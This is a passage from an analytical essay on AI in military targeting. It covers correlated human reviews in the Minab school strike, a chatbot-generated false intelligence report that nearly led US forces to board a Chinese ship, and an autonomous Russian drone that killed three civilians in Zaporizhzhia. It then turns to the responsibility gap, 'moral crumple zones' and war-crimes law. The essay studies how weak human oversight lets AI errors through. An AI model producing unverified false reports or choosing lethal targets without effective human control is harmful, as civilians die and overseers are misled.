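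A rough calculation illustrates the effect of the cut. If the team had four 12-hour days to review 1,000 targets, ten people could spend nearly half an hour on each, while one person would have less than three minutes. Half an hour is probably enough to find a school on a public map, but three minutes might be enough only if the school came up in the first search. Still, the officials said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about Minab, and extra reviewers would help only if someone consulted them.

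The strike could therefore have happened without Maven, and the same record could have misled someone at any time in the preceding years. Maven probably made it more likely that the site would be attacked on the first morning and less likely that a person would look at it closely. The published information does not show how large either effect was.

### Why several reviews missed the same mistake

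If an analyst, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a commander all start from the same database entry, they are mostly checking whether the rest of the file is consistent with it, so their approvals are not four independent tests of the target. The lawyer asks whether it is lawful to attack a naval facility of the Guard, which it generally is, and the planner asks whether destroying it would help to paralyse Iran's forces, which it might. If the entry is wrong and the building is a school, each of them can do the job well and still approve the strike.

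Suppose 100 targets on a list are wrong. For 40 of them, the mistake shows up in the file, perhaps as a photograph that doesn't match the description. For the other 60, the file is consistent, and only outside information would reveal the mistake. Five people review each file in turn, and each reviewer catches half of the visible mistakes that reach them and none of the hidden ones.

Each reviewer would catch 20 of the 100 mistakes if given the whole list. The five reviews together remove nearly all of the visible mistakes but none of the hidden ones, so 61 wrong targets get through. A commander who knew each reviewer's catch rate and assumed that the reviews were independent would expect only about 33 to get through (100 × 0.8⁵).

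| Reviews | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|
| Five independent reviews, as the commander imagines them | 33 |
| Five reviews of the same file | 61 |
| Six reviews of the same file | 61 |
| Five reviews of the same file, plus one person with outside information who catches half of all remaining mistakes | 31 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a sixth reader of the same file barely reduces the number of mistakes, while one person with a new satellite image or a search engine halves it. Whenever reviewers depend on a shared source, extra approvals increase confidence much faster than they increase safety. This may be why confidence in the Minab classification stayed high from one stage to the next.

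Some checks that look separate rely on the same source. Commanders keep a no-strike list of places their forces must not attack, such as schools and hospitals. According to the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, MIDB is the national database for both the target lists and the no-strike lists. If MIDB records a school as a naval facility, the same error that puts the school on the target list is likely to keep it off the no-strike list, so comparing the two lists would find no conflict.

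Maven's breadth can mislead people in the same way, because it draws on so many streams of data that one of them seems bound to reveal a mistake. Radar tracks and fuel requirements don't show who uses a building. If only one stream does, and it is wrong, the others won't reveal the error. The one source that could have corrected the record, the analyst's 2019 remark, was in a tool that wasn't connected to the database.

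The Pentagon had procedures meant to bring in outside information. When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to update and verify them with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. Commanders can also order *target vetting*, in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a target is. The doctrine makes vetting optional, but a former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip it for the first day of a war. Central Command vetted targets before the attack on Iran. If it vetted this one, someone failed to obtain a recent image or to understand it.

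So the shared record excuses some of the reviewers more than others. A lawyer with a consistent file and a thousand other targets to consider had little chance of discovering the school. The people assigned to refresh old intelligence cannot use their reliance on the database as an excuse, because their job was to check whether it was still right. The commanders who set the schedule are responsible for whether those people had enough time to do so.

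### The report about the Chinese ship

During the same war, software nearly drew the United States into a confrontation with China, and in this case the software seems to have created the error itself. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026), an intelligence report circulated through the American military in the spring saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

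The report began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

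The military moved to intercept the ship. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four of CNN's sources said that the military had acted on the report, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and discovered how the analyst had produced it. One source called the report "entirely false".

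The analyst appears to have made a commission error by passing on a chatbot's wrong answer. It may have been automation bias in the strict sense if the analyst could have checked the cargo against the original manifest and didn't. But if the manifest listed chemicals or machine parts that only a specialist could interpret, the analyst may have had no practical way to tell that the chatbot was wrong. The fault would then lie more in sending out an unverified answer without making clear that it came from a chatbot.

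The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. Officers should know that chatbots make things up, so a commander who saw the answer in a chatbot might have asked where it came from. But a report in the official format looks like the work of people who have checked their sources, and it can hide weak evidence, as the F-14 tag did on the Vincennes.

Unlike the reviewers at Minab, the officials who stopped the operation checked the evidence behind the report. They also had more opportunity to do so, because the ship would take time to reach and was a single target rather than one of a thousand. Even if American troops had boarded the ship, they could still have inspected the cargo and learned that the report was wrong, which is not possible with a missile strike, though shots might have been fired by then.

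One caught error does not show that human oversight is reliable, because a military also needs to know how many errors it missed. People caught this error when aircraft were already on their way, and what made them look again is not publicly known. If a closer look is routine before boarding a foreign ship, then a safeguard worked, although late. If they looked again only because one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through.

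The incident may not have been unique. One source told CNN that similar false answers had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since the tools became common. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*. Officials also said that the government has no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that some officials blamed pressure on analysts to produce reports faster. If those officials are right, telling analysts to be more careful will achieve little while their superiors reward speed.

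All of these articles summarise CNN's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence replied to CNN's questions. The sources blame the chatbot for the mistake, but without the manifest nobody outside the government can judge whether a human analyst working alone would have made it too.

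## A drone that chose its own target, and the responsibility gap

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had sent it to the station but left its onboard software to pick the exact object to hit. The drone struck the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Apparently nobody who could have stopped the drone was watching, whereas officers approved the target at Minab and officials called off the operation in the case of the Chinese ship.

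Philosophers have worried since the 2000s that weapons like this may cause wrongful deaths for which nobody can fairly be blamed, a problem called the responsibility gap. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia are a rather poor example of this problem, though they look like an obvious one.

### What the software chose

Most of the public evidence comes from a New York Times investigation published in August. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), the investigation relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and others of the same model, the Molniya. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Investigators found that they contained the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia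 computer that costs a few hundred dollars.

The missing antennas do not prove much by themselves. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, points out that a drone without antennas might simply follow a programmed route. Better evidence comes from an unencrypted module that Ukrainian experts say they read. They say it held pictures of the terrain, which would keep the drone on course, and code showing which objects its makers had trained it to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

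Ukraine is a party to the war, and outsiders have seen only part of this evidence. The Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that if the findings are correct, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone using such a system. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) repeats her claim without that condition.

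Both armies already used machine vision to lock onto a target that an operator had chosen. Here the software chose the object itself, within a place the operators had chosen. That probably makes the drone an autonomous weapon under the understanding read out at the Geneva talks, since its users had specified only a type of target. But headlines such as *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) can suggest that no person had picked a target at all.

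The software's choice also had little to do with who died. The drone failed to get round a building and never reached a tank, where the explosion might have killed more people. An artillery shell aimed at the same petrol station could have fallen short and killed the same three people, and nobody would have asked whether a human was to blame.

### Candidates for blame

The operators are the most obvious candidates for responsibility. If they knew they were sending explosives to an ordinary petrol station, they could foresee that customers and passers-by might die, and not knowing which tank the software would pick does not excuse them. They would have a better excuse if a superior had given them the coordinates and told them the place was an army fuel depot. They could do nothing after launch because the drone had no radio link.

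Their commanders had time to learn how the weapon behaved. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the attack, Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, quoted an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister as saying that Russian forces had started using the autonomous Molniya there in large numbers. The commanders may still have learned little, since a drone without a transmitter cannot send back pictures of what it hits. They are largely at fault for this ignorance, because they chose to send a weapon they could not observe into an inhabited city.

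The programmers are harder to identify. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, traces the Molniya to experiments by civilian engineers and volunteer groups that the state later took up. But someone decided to train the software to find propane tanks, which stand beside homes and restaurants as well as on military bases. Programmers who believed the drone would fly only to army depots are less to blame than those who knew it would fly to petrol stations.

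Nvidia says it does not sell the computer in Russia and cannot track each one that resellers pass on. According to The Insider, Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a new Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, after Western export restrictions had begun. It would be harsh to blame a company for one misuse of a device it also sells to students, but each such discovery gives Nvidia more reason to look into its resellers.

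Russia as a state can pay compensation, and other states can condemn it. But blaming only the state doesn't identify which officials chose the target or approved the weapon, and those officials may prefer not to be identified.

The colonel in charge of Zaporizhzhia's air defences told the Times that machines now make the decision to strike. That is a fair description of how the drone works, but it doesn't make sense to blame the drone. Its software compared camera images with patterns from its training, and it did not understand what a petrol station is for or that people can die there.

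So the actual attack probably leaves no gap, because people chose the station. A gap is more plausible if the facts are different. Suppose operators send the same drone to a military fuel depot, and the software picks out a propane tank behind a school canteen across the road. The explosion kills a cook. Nobody meant to attack the school, and nobody knew the software would choose that tank.

### Matthias on machines that learn

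The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias, a programmer who turned to philosophy. The philosopher John Danaher has called the original paper "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023), but it started a large debate. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between different courses of action.
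2. The maker of an ordinary machine passes this control to the operator through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. The operator answers for the results while the machine works as described, and the maker answers if it does not.
3. A machine that keeps learning during use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
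4. Neither of them therefore has enough control over such actions to be responsible for them.

Under the ordinary rule, someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Matthias contrasts this with a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since the manufacturer installed it, and it learns partly by trial and error, so mistakes are a normal part of how it works. Matthias concludes that the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented the delay.

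The third premise does not seem true of the Molniya. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the drone was a preprogrammed tool whose makers had trained it in virtual reality to track particular objects. If he is right, the software stopped learning before take-off, and its makers could have tested the finished version as often as they liked.

Matthias also points out that a neural network contains no list of rules that anyone can read, so its makers have to discover what it will do by trying it out. This point does apply to the software in the canteen case. Its makers may not have known that it would ever choose a tank across the road instead, but they could have shown it two tanks and watched which one it picked.

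Matthias also requires a great deal of foresight before he holds anyone responsible. The manufacturer could know that learning lifts sometimes strand people, even if it could not know that this executive would miss this meeting. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who fails to warn buyers of the danger might be responsible for selling the lift, but he treats this as a separate point. With a weapon, the main point is often whether anyone should have built or used it.

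### Sparrow on weapons with their own reasons

Matthias starts from a general account of control, whereas Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from what people owe each other in war:

1. A war can be just only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. If an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime had a person done it, the candidates are its designers, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
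3. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less its actions come from the designers or the officer, and the less fair it is to hold them responsible.
4. Holding the machine responsible is not satisfactory either.
5. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons.

Sparrow gives several reasons for the first premise. Killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. And if nobody can identify the people responsible for war crimes, nobody can prosecute them, which would make future wars worse. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

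Sparrow's central example is an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated AI, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does this for reasons of its own, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because it has malfunctioned or mistaken them for anyone else. The Molniya had no such reasons, and it missed what it was aiming at. Sparrow sets aside "fire and forget" weapons, which pursue a target or choose a path within narrow limits, because he thinks they raise the same ethical questions as other long-range weapons. A drone with a fixed list of objects to hit seems closer to those than to his aircraft, so his argument gives little reason to think that its users escape responsibility.

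The third and fourth premises are also hard to reconcile. If a machine's choices are independent enough to relieve its designers of responsibility, it is unclear why the machine shouldn't bear that responsibility itself. But if the machine is too simple to bear any, its "choices" seem to result from what people did when they built and launched it. Robillard (2017) takes the second view in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, arguing that the only real decisions are human ones.

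Sparrow replies that he expects advanced AI to fall in a grey area between machines whose actions are fully determined by other people's choices and agents that can answer for their own actions. That is a coherent possibility, and his argument would apply to such machines if they ever exist. No published evidence suggests that the Molniya is one of them.

Other philosophers have reconsidered whether to punish the machine. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* examines the objection that a robot's wrongs leave "no appropriate subject of punishment". A weapon that destroys itself in the attack leaves nothing to punish, and if scrapping a drone counted as punishment, the army that used it would face very little penalty.

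### Blame for taking the risk

A common reply to both arguments is that people can be to blame for a death without having predicted it in detail. A man who fires a gun into the air at a wedding cannot know where the bullet will land. If it kills a guest, he is responsible, because he knew it had to land somewhere. Similarly, an officer who launches a weapon that might pick the wrong tank risks other people's lives, and he fully controls whether to launch it.

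The reply is more convincing for commanders than for operators. Suppose each drone has a 0.3 percent chance of picking a wrong target and killing a civilian. An operator who launches one drone will very probably kill no civilians, but a commander who orders 1,000 launches has about a 95 percent chance of killing at least one (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). If each launch has a different operator, each takes only a small risk, and the operator whose drone killed the canteen cook may see the death as bad luck. The commander cannot, because he could expect about three such deaths from the launches he ordered.

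A drone that has passed its tests can still choose the wrong target. If it flew 300 test flights without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 launches would produce about ten wrong targets. Tests over an empty range also provide little evidence of how the software behaves near a school. A commander who knows this cannot claim that a strike on the wrong target was unforeseeable.

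The reply does not cover every case. Sometimes a risk is worth taking, as when a commander has to destroy a missile battery and the drone is less likely to hurt civilians than anything else he has. If the software then targets the canteen instead, he has done nothing wrong, and neither has anyone else who did their job properly. Those who use this reply can say that the same is true when a carefully aimed shell goes astray, and that nobody thinks shells create a special problem about responsibility. An autonomous weapon seems to add only the possibility of a kind of failure nobody has seen before. Such a failure would leave a real gap in responsibility, but it should become rarer as armies gain experience with the weapon.

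### Sharing blame and accepting it in advance

Several people may have contributed to the cook's death. Perhaps an engineer skipped the test with two tanks, an officer let the software search too wide an area, and a planner failed to mark the school on the map. Some philosophers conclude that AI produces too many responsible people, and that no one seems responsible only because people habitually look for a single culprit. Blame doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. If any one of the three could have saved the cook by doing their job properly, each is fully responsible for the death.

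However, sharing responsibility does not put people at fault if they did nothing wrong. On some accounts, everyone in the chain is responsible for the result, even if they were not careless, so that they all have a reason to improve it. That may be a good way to make organisations safer, but applied strictly it would also hold responsible the engineers who designed a general-purpose computer for robots.

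Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have proposed that the people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon willingly accept moral responsibility in advance for whatever it does. They call this a *moral gambit*, and Chomanski (2023) describes and criticises it in *A Moral Bind?* Those who take the gambit know that the weapon may do something nobody predicted, and hope that nothing goes wrong. To make this fair, Taddeo and Blanchard want armed forces to use systems that people can interpret, give decision-makers a thorough understanding of them, and set up audits and ways of compensating for mistakes.

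They allow the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones a person would be gambling with other people's lives. They classify weapons by purpose, so a drone meant to destroy a propane tank might count as non-lethal. But they expect the army to reduce the risk of deaths as far as possible, and flying explosives to a petrol station does not do that.

Chomanski doubts that armed forces would hold anyone to such a promise. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon admitted a tragic mistake but punished nobody. General McKenzie, who had also overseen the raid at Barisha, was one of the two commanders who recommended that nobody be punished. Chomanski cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that American military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when their own conduct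 is in question.

He also worries that if the promise did have consequences, officers might refuse to use a weapon that would have saved lives, because people rarely blame anyone for failing to prevent deaths. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, although the average review took more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

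The first of these criticisms seems better supported, since it rests on how armed forces have treated their own members. Over-caution is more likely in a drug regulator than in an army under pressure to win a war, though Chomanski points to United Nations peacekeepers who have feared punishment for using force more than punishment for standing by.

Another problem with the gambit, even if armies enforced it perfectly, is that volunteering to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy. Someone who promises to answer for a neighbour's dog may have to pay if it bites a visitor, but his promise does not mean he was careless with the lead. Similarly, an officer who accepts the gambit can owe the cook's family an explanation and an apology, and may have to resign, but he is not guilty of her death if he had no real way to prevent it.

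### Gaps that somebody chose

The Molniya's operators could not stop it because it had no antenna. The designers probably left the antenna out so that Ukraine could not jam the signal. That is a good military reason, but the people who chose to build a drone that operators could not stop cannot use the lack of control as an excuse. Armies make similar decisions when they skip tests, keep no record of what the software detected, or divide the work so that nobody sees all of it.

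Matthias now appears to see the gap partly as a matter of power. In 2023 he told The Irish Times that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". His 2004 paper treated giving up learning machines as unrealistic, but a society that keeps them can still decide what their makers must test, record and pay for.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that the phrase "responsibility gap" covers several gaps, including one in culpability and one in public accountability. An army can close the accountability gap even if the culpability gap remains. If nobody deserves blame for what happened at the canteen, a general can still be required to explain publicly why the drone was flying near a school and to show what the army has changed since.

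This reply can be taken too far. Better records and testing make it easier to find existing fault and harder to be innocently ignorant, but no institution can test for everything, and some decisions that look harmless turn out to be mistakes only after someone has died.

### Living with a gap

Even if some gaps remain, they may not be a reason to give up the weapons. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge volume, argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create a gap, and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. People already accept some losses that are nobody's fault. Matthias mentions a technician who loses a Mars rover in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody blames her, and society bears the loss.

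In a hypothetical campaign, soldiers choosing targets by hand would wrongly kill 100 civilians, mostly through carelessness, while an autonomous weapon would wrongly kill 20, with nobody at fault. Anyone who rejects the weapon because of the responsibility gap has to justify 80 more deaths for the sake of having someone to blame. Filler makes the related point that refusing to use AI that could reduce civilian harm may also leave a commander with dirty hands, meaning moral guilt for a choice in which every option does some wrong.

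The comparison depends on numbers that no army has published for a weapon that picks its own targets. It also matters who bears the loss. The society that sent the rover to Mars bears the loss itself, whereas the people of Zaporizhzhia bore the losses from a Russian experiment they had no say in and got nothing from. A responsibility gap is easier to tolerate if the army that benefits from the weapon compensates the victims without requiring proof of fault. Compensation would also give the army a reason to keep improving the weapon. But it would not give the families a person who can say why their relatives died, which Sparrow thinks they are owed.

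### What a human approver changes

Requiring a person to approve each target might avoid responsibility gaps. Matthias calls this a trivial solution and rejects it for the machines he has in mind, because people build them for situations where no expert is available. Sparrow thinks it would work for a while, but he expects battles to speed up until waiting for approval puts an army at a disadvantage and armies let the machine decide.

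Even before armies remove the human approver, they can give him too little time to be of any use, as the officers who used Lavender described. He may then serve as what M. C. Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator may take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and had returned control to them at a very bad moment.

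In the canteen case, an army could fit the drone with a radio link and require a lieutenant to approve the tank as a target before the drone dives. Suppose she approves it and the cook dies. The strike is equally wrongful in each row of this table, but the lieutenant has different amounts of time and information.

| What the lieutenant has | What she does | Category | Who else may be at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
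| Two minutes, and video that shows a playground beside the tank | Approves without watching it | Culpable error | A commander who knew that she never watched the videos |
| Four seconds, and the same video | Misses the playground, and an inquiry blames her | Moral crumple zone | Whoever set the time limit |
| Two minutes, but only a close-up of the tank | Studies it and approves | Excusable error | Whoever decided that a close-up was enough |
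| Two minutes and the full video, but the canteen looks exactly like part of the depot | Watches it, checks an up-to-date map and approves | Responsibility gap | Nobody, if the army had tested the software and planned the attack carefully |

The boundaries between the rows are gradual. Suppose a careful reviewer would notice the playground in 90 out of 100 such cases if she had two minutes, but in only 5 if she had four seconds, and a careless reviewer would never notice it. The lieutenant's carelessness then makes a difference in 90 cases when he has two minutes, but in only 5 when he has four seconds. In the other 95, the cook would have died even with a careful reviewer at the screen. The lieutenant might still deserve criticism for not trying, but most of the blame for the deaths belongs to the person who chose to allow only four seconds.

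Adding an approver can therefore close the responsibility gap or only appear to close it. Suppose the drone would otherwise have attacked on its own. A lieutenant with two minutes and the full video saves most of the cooks, and it is fair to hold her responsible for any she carelessly fails to save. A lieutenant with four seconds saves almost none of them, yet she is recorded as having approved every strike. Under either arrangement, the army can truthfully report that a person approved every target.

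People can also use the idea of a crumple zone as an excuse they do not deserve. An officer who had two minutes and did not watch the video may say that the system was designed to make her fail. To judge that claim, investigators need to know how long she had and what was on her screen.

### Blaming the machine

Pfaff also warns that if people know nobody is to blame for some of the harm a machine does, they will be tempted to blame the machine even when a person is at fault. "The software did something nobody could have predicted" then becomes a believable excuse, which an officer who relied too heavily on the software can use as easily as one who was careful but unlucky.

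A few real responsibility gaps can make other cases harder to judge. Suppose that 100 wrongful strikes involve the same system, that nobody was at fault in 10 of them, and that all 100 officers say the system was unpredictable. Without a record of what each officer saw, an inquiry cannot tell which 10 cases were nobody's fault. If it believes everyone, 90 people escape blame they deserve, and if it believes nobody, it blames 10 innocent people.

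The excuse also adds to the moral hazard Pfaff describes, because an officer who expects the inquiry to believe her has less reason to watch the video. If inquiries usually blame the approver instead, she may start to reject sound recommendations.

Records of what each officer saw would make both mistakes less likely, but they would also show who set the time limit and who decided to launch. A commander who wants to avoid those questions can benefit from either mistake, because an inquiry that blames the lieutenant or the software overlooks his role.

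## When a targeting error is a crime

The captain who approved the strike on the baker's van may deserve moral blame for not opening the photograph, but she almost certainly committed no war crime. To convict her of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to prove what she knew and intended when she approved the strike, and carelessness is not enough. Her army may still have broken the law of war, and her state may owe the driver's family compensation, even if no court could convict anyone.

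### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, examines how this applies to people who trust a machine too much. The prosecutor must show that the accused directed an attack, that its target was civilians, and that she intended to target civilians. Under Article 30 of the Statute, she must also have been aware of the facts that made them civilians.

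The captain directed an attack, and the man in the van was a civilian. But she believed he was an enemy courier, so she neither knew he was a civilian nor intended to attack one. Coco expects the same result in most cases where a person fails to recognise a machine's error, whether they followed its advice against other evidence or had stopped watching it closely (which psychologists call *complacency*).

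Article 32 treats such an error as a defence, called *mistake of fact*. The mistake must be honest but need not be reasonable, although judges may infer from a wildly unreasonable belief that the accused is lying about having held it. The mistake must also negate the intent or knowledge that the crime requires, so an officer who attacks one civilian believing him to be a different civilian has no defence.

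The war crime of causing excessive civilian harm is even harder to prove against someone misled by software. The court's rules require that the attacker personally judged the harm to be excessive, and an officer whose system failed to show a family next door to the target never made that judgment.

### Whether knowing of a risk is enough

Lawyers disagree about whether *recklessness*, which means being aware of a risk and going ahead anyway, is enough to make an attack on civilians a crime. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I counts it as sufficient for the crime of wilfully attacking civilians, but excludes ordinary negligence. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia followed this definition. In the 2009 case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges required the accused to be aware that the consequences were almost certain. In later judgments, the ICC accepted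 the fact that an attack was indiscriminate as evidence of intent, but the accused must at least have known that civilians were in the area.

The choice of standard would matter a lot for a system like Lavender. If a reviewer knows that about one name in ten is wrong, he accepts about a 10 percent chance of attacking a civilian each time he approves a name. Accepting that risk might be reckless, but he is far from certain that any particular name is wrong. A commander who approves 100 such names can be more than 99.99 percent sure that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰, if the errors are independent). He could still argue that he intended every attack to hit a militant, and a court might consider each attack separately.

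Taking a known risk can't always count as recklessness, or nearly all targeting would be criminal. A court would have to decide whether the risk was justified, which depends on what the attack was meant to achieve and how much checking was possible.

*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), by Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, examines whether a lower standard would solve the problem, both for AI that supports targeting decisions and for semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Asser Institute's summary, *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, Bo concluded that even a lower standard would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes the conditions in which people think and decide.

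Coco's analysis suggests this is because recklessness requires the accused to have noticed the risk, and people who trust a machine too much may not notice it. The bias that causes the mistake can therefore also defeat the charge under either standard.

### The officer who didn't look and the officer who deferred

The captain showed weak automation bias. If she had opened the photograph and deferred to the system anyway, she would have shown strong automation bias. The table applies Coco's account of the law to variations on the two cases. The last column assumes that a state has made negligent attacks on civilians a crime, which it may do under its own law.

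| What the officer did | Intent and knowledge (ICC) | Recklessness | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the photograph closed and never thought the system might be wrong | No crime | No crime | Guilty if a reasonable officer would have looked |
| Left it closed because she suspected it would show a civilian | Uncertain | Probably guilty | Guilty |
| Saw it, had real doubts, and deferred | Probably no crime | Probably guilty | Guilty if deferring was unreasonable |
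| Saw it, and the system's record removed her doubts | No crime | Probably no crime | Guilty if deferring was unreasonable |
| Saw it, realised the driver was a civilian, and approved anyway | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The second row is uncertain because of *wilful blindness*, where someone realises that a fact is very probably true but avoids confirming it so that she can deny knowing it. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, proposes treating this as knowledge under Article 30. No ICC judgment had accepted his reading when Coco wrote, and Coco adds that a wilfully blind officer might still lack the intent to make civilians the object of the attack.

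A prosecutor would find it hardest to prove the difference between the third and fourth rows. In both, the officer saw the same photograph and pressed the same button. The cases differ only in her remaining doubt, and unless she told a colleague about it or wrote it down, the prosecutor would have to infer it from how clear the photograph was.

An officer who supervises a weapon and fails to stop it presents a further problem, because she did not approve the attack. In the Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime*, Bo considers a weapon designed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. Whether failing to stop it is a crime depends largely on whether a legal system treats an omission as equivalent to an act. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), that equivalence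 seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result. Additional Protocol I requires a result, death or serious injury, but the Rome Statute punishes directing the attack itself. So prosecutors may find it easier to charge an officer who had to approve an attack than one who could only veto it.

### The duty to check

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The United States has not joined the protocol, but lawyers widely regard this duty as binding on all states by custom. Unlike a war crime under the Rome Statute, a breach of this duty does not depend on what the attacker intended.

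Natali Gbele, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), explains that "feasible" means practicable given the time, information and equipment available. A commander who relies on intelligence from others must still assess its reliability. Gbele argues that the commander must now also assess the AI system that processed it, since an officer's approval does little to verify a target if faulty software determines what the officer sees.

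The captain probably breached this duty. An officer with only ten seconds probably did not, but whoever set that limit may have.

A breach of Article 57 is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, as Bo points out in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). If the captain claimed she honestly believed the driver was a courier, a prosecutor could ask why she had avoided looking at the one picture that might have changed her mind.

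### When the subordinate is innocent

Under the doctrine of *command responsibility* in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit those crimes, and he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than the one for the person who carries out the attack, so Article 28 seems like a good way to hold commanders liable when they ignore automation bias among their staff.

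On the usual reading, command responsibility requires that a subordinate committed a crime. If the captain made an honest mistake, there was no crime for her commander to prevent, even if he knew that she never opened the files. Coco doubts that command responsibility can apply in such cases.

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose treating a "crime" as a prohibited act, whether or not anyone is to blame for it, which would let a court hold a commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Coco notes that courts have not adopted this view. Their approach also treats the commander's failure as a separate offence, a kind of dereliction of duty, whereas many lawyers see it as a way of sharing in the subordinate's crime. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, also advocate applying command responsibility to target selection by AI.

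A commander who orders a strike on a listed person he knows to be a civilian can be guilty of a crime even if the officer who carries out the order doesn't know this and is innocent. But a commander who only sets a fast pace and a low threshold for targeting doesn't know that any particular person on the list is a civilian.

### What a state owes

A state can be responsible for a targeting error even if no individual is guilty of a crime. According to SIPRI (2022), a peace research institute in Stockholm, state responsibility is separate from criminal responsibility and arises when someone breaches an international obligation and the law attributes that person's conduct to the state. The law attributes the conduct of soldiers on duty to their state, so if the captain failed to take a feasible precaution, her state breached the law, whatever she believed about the driver.

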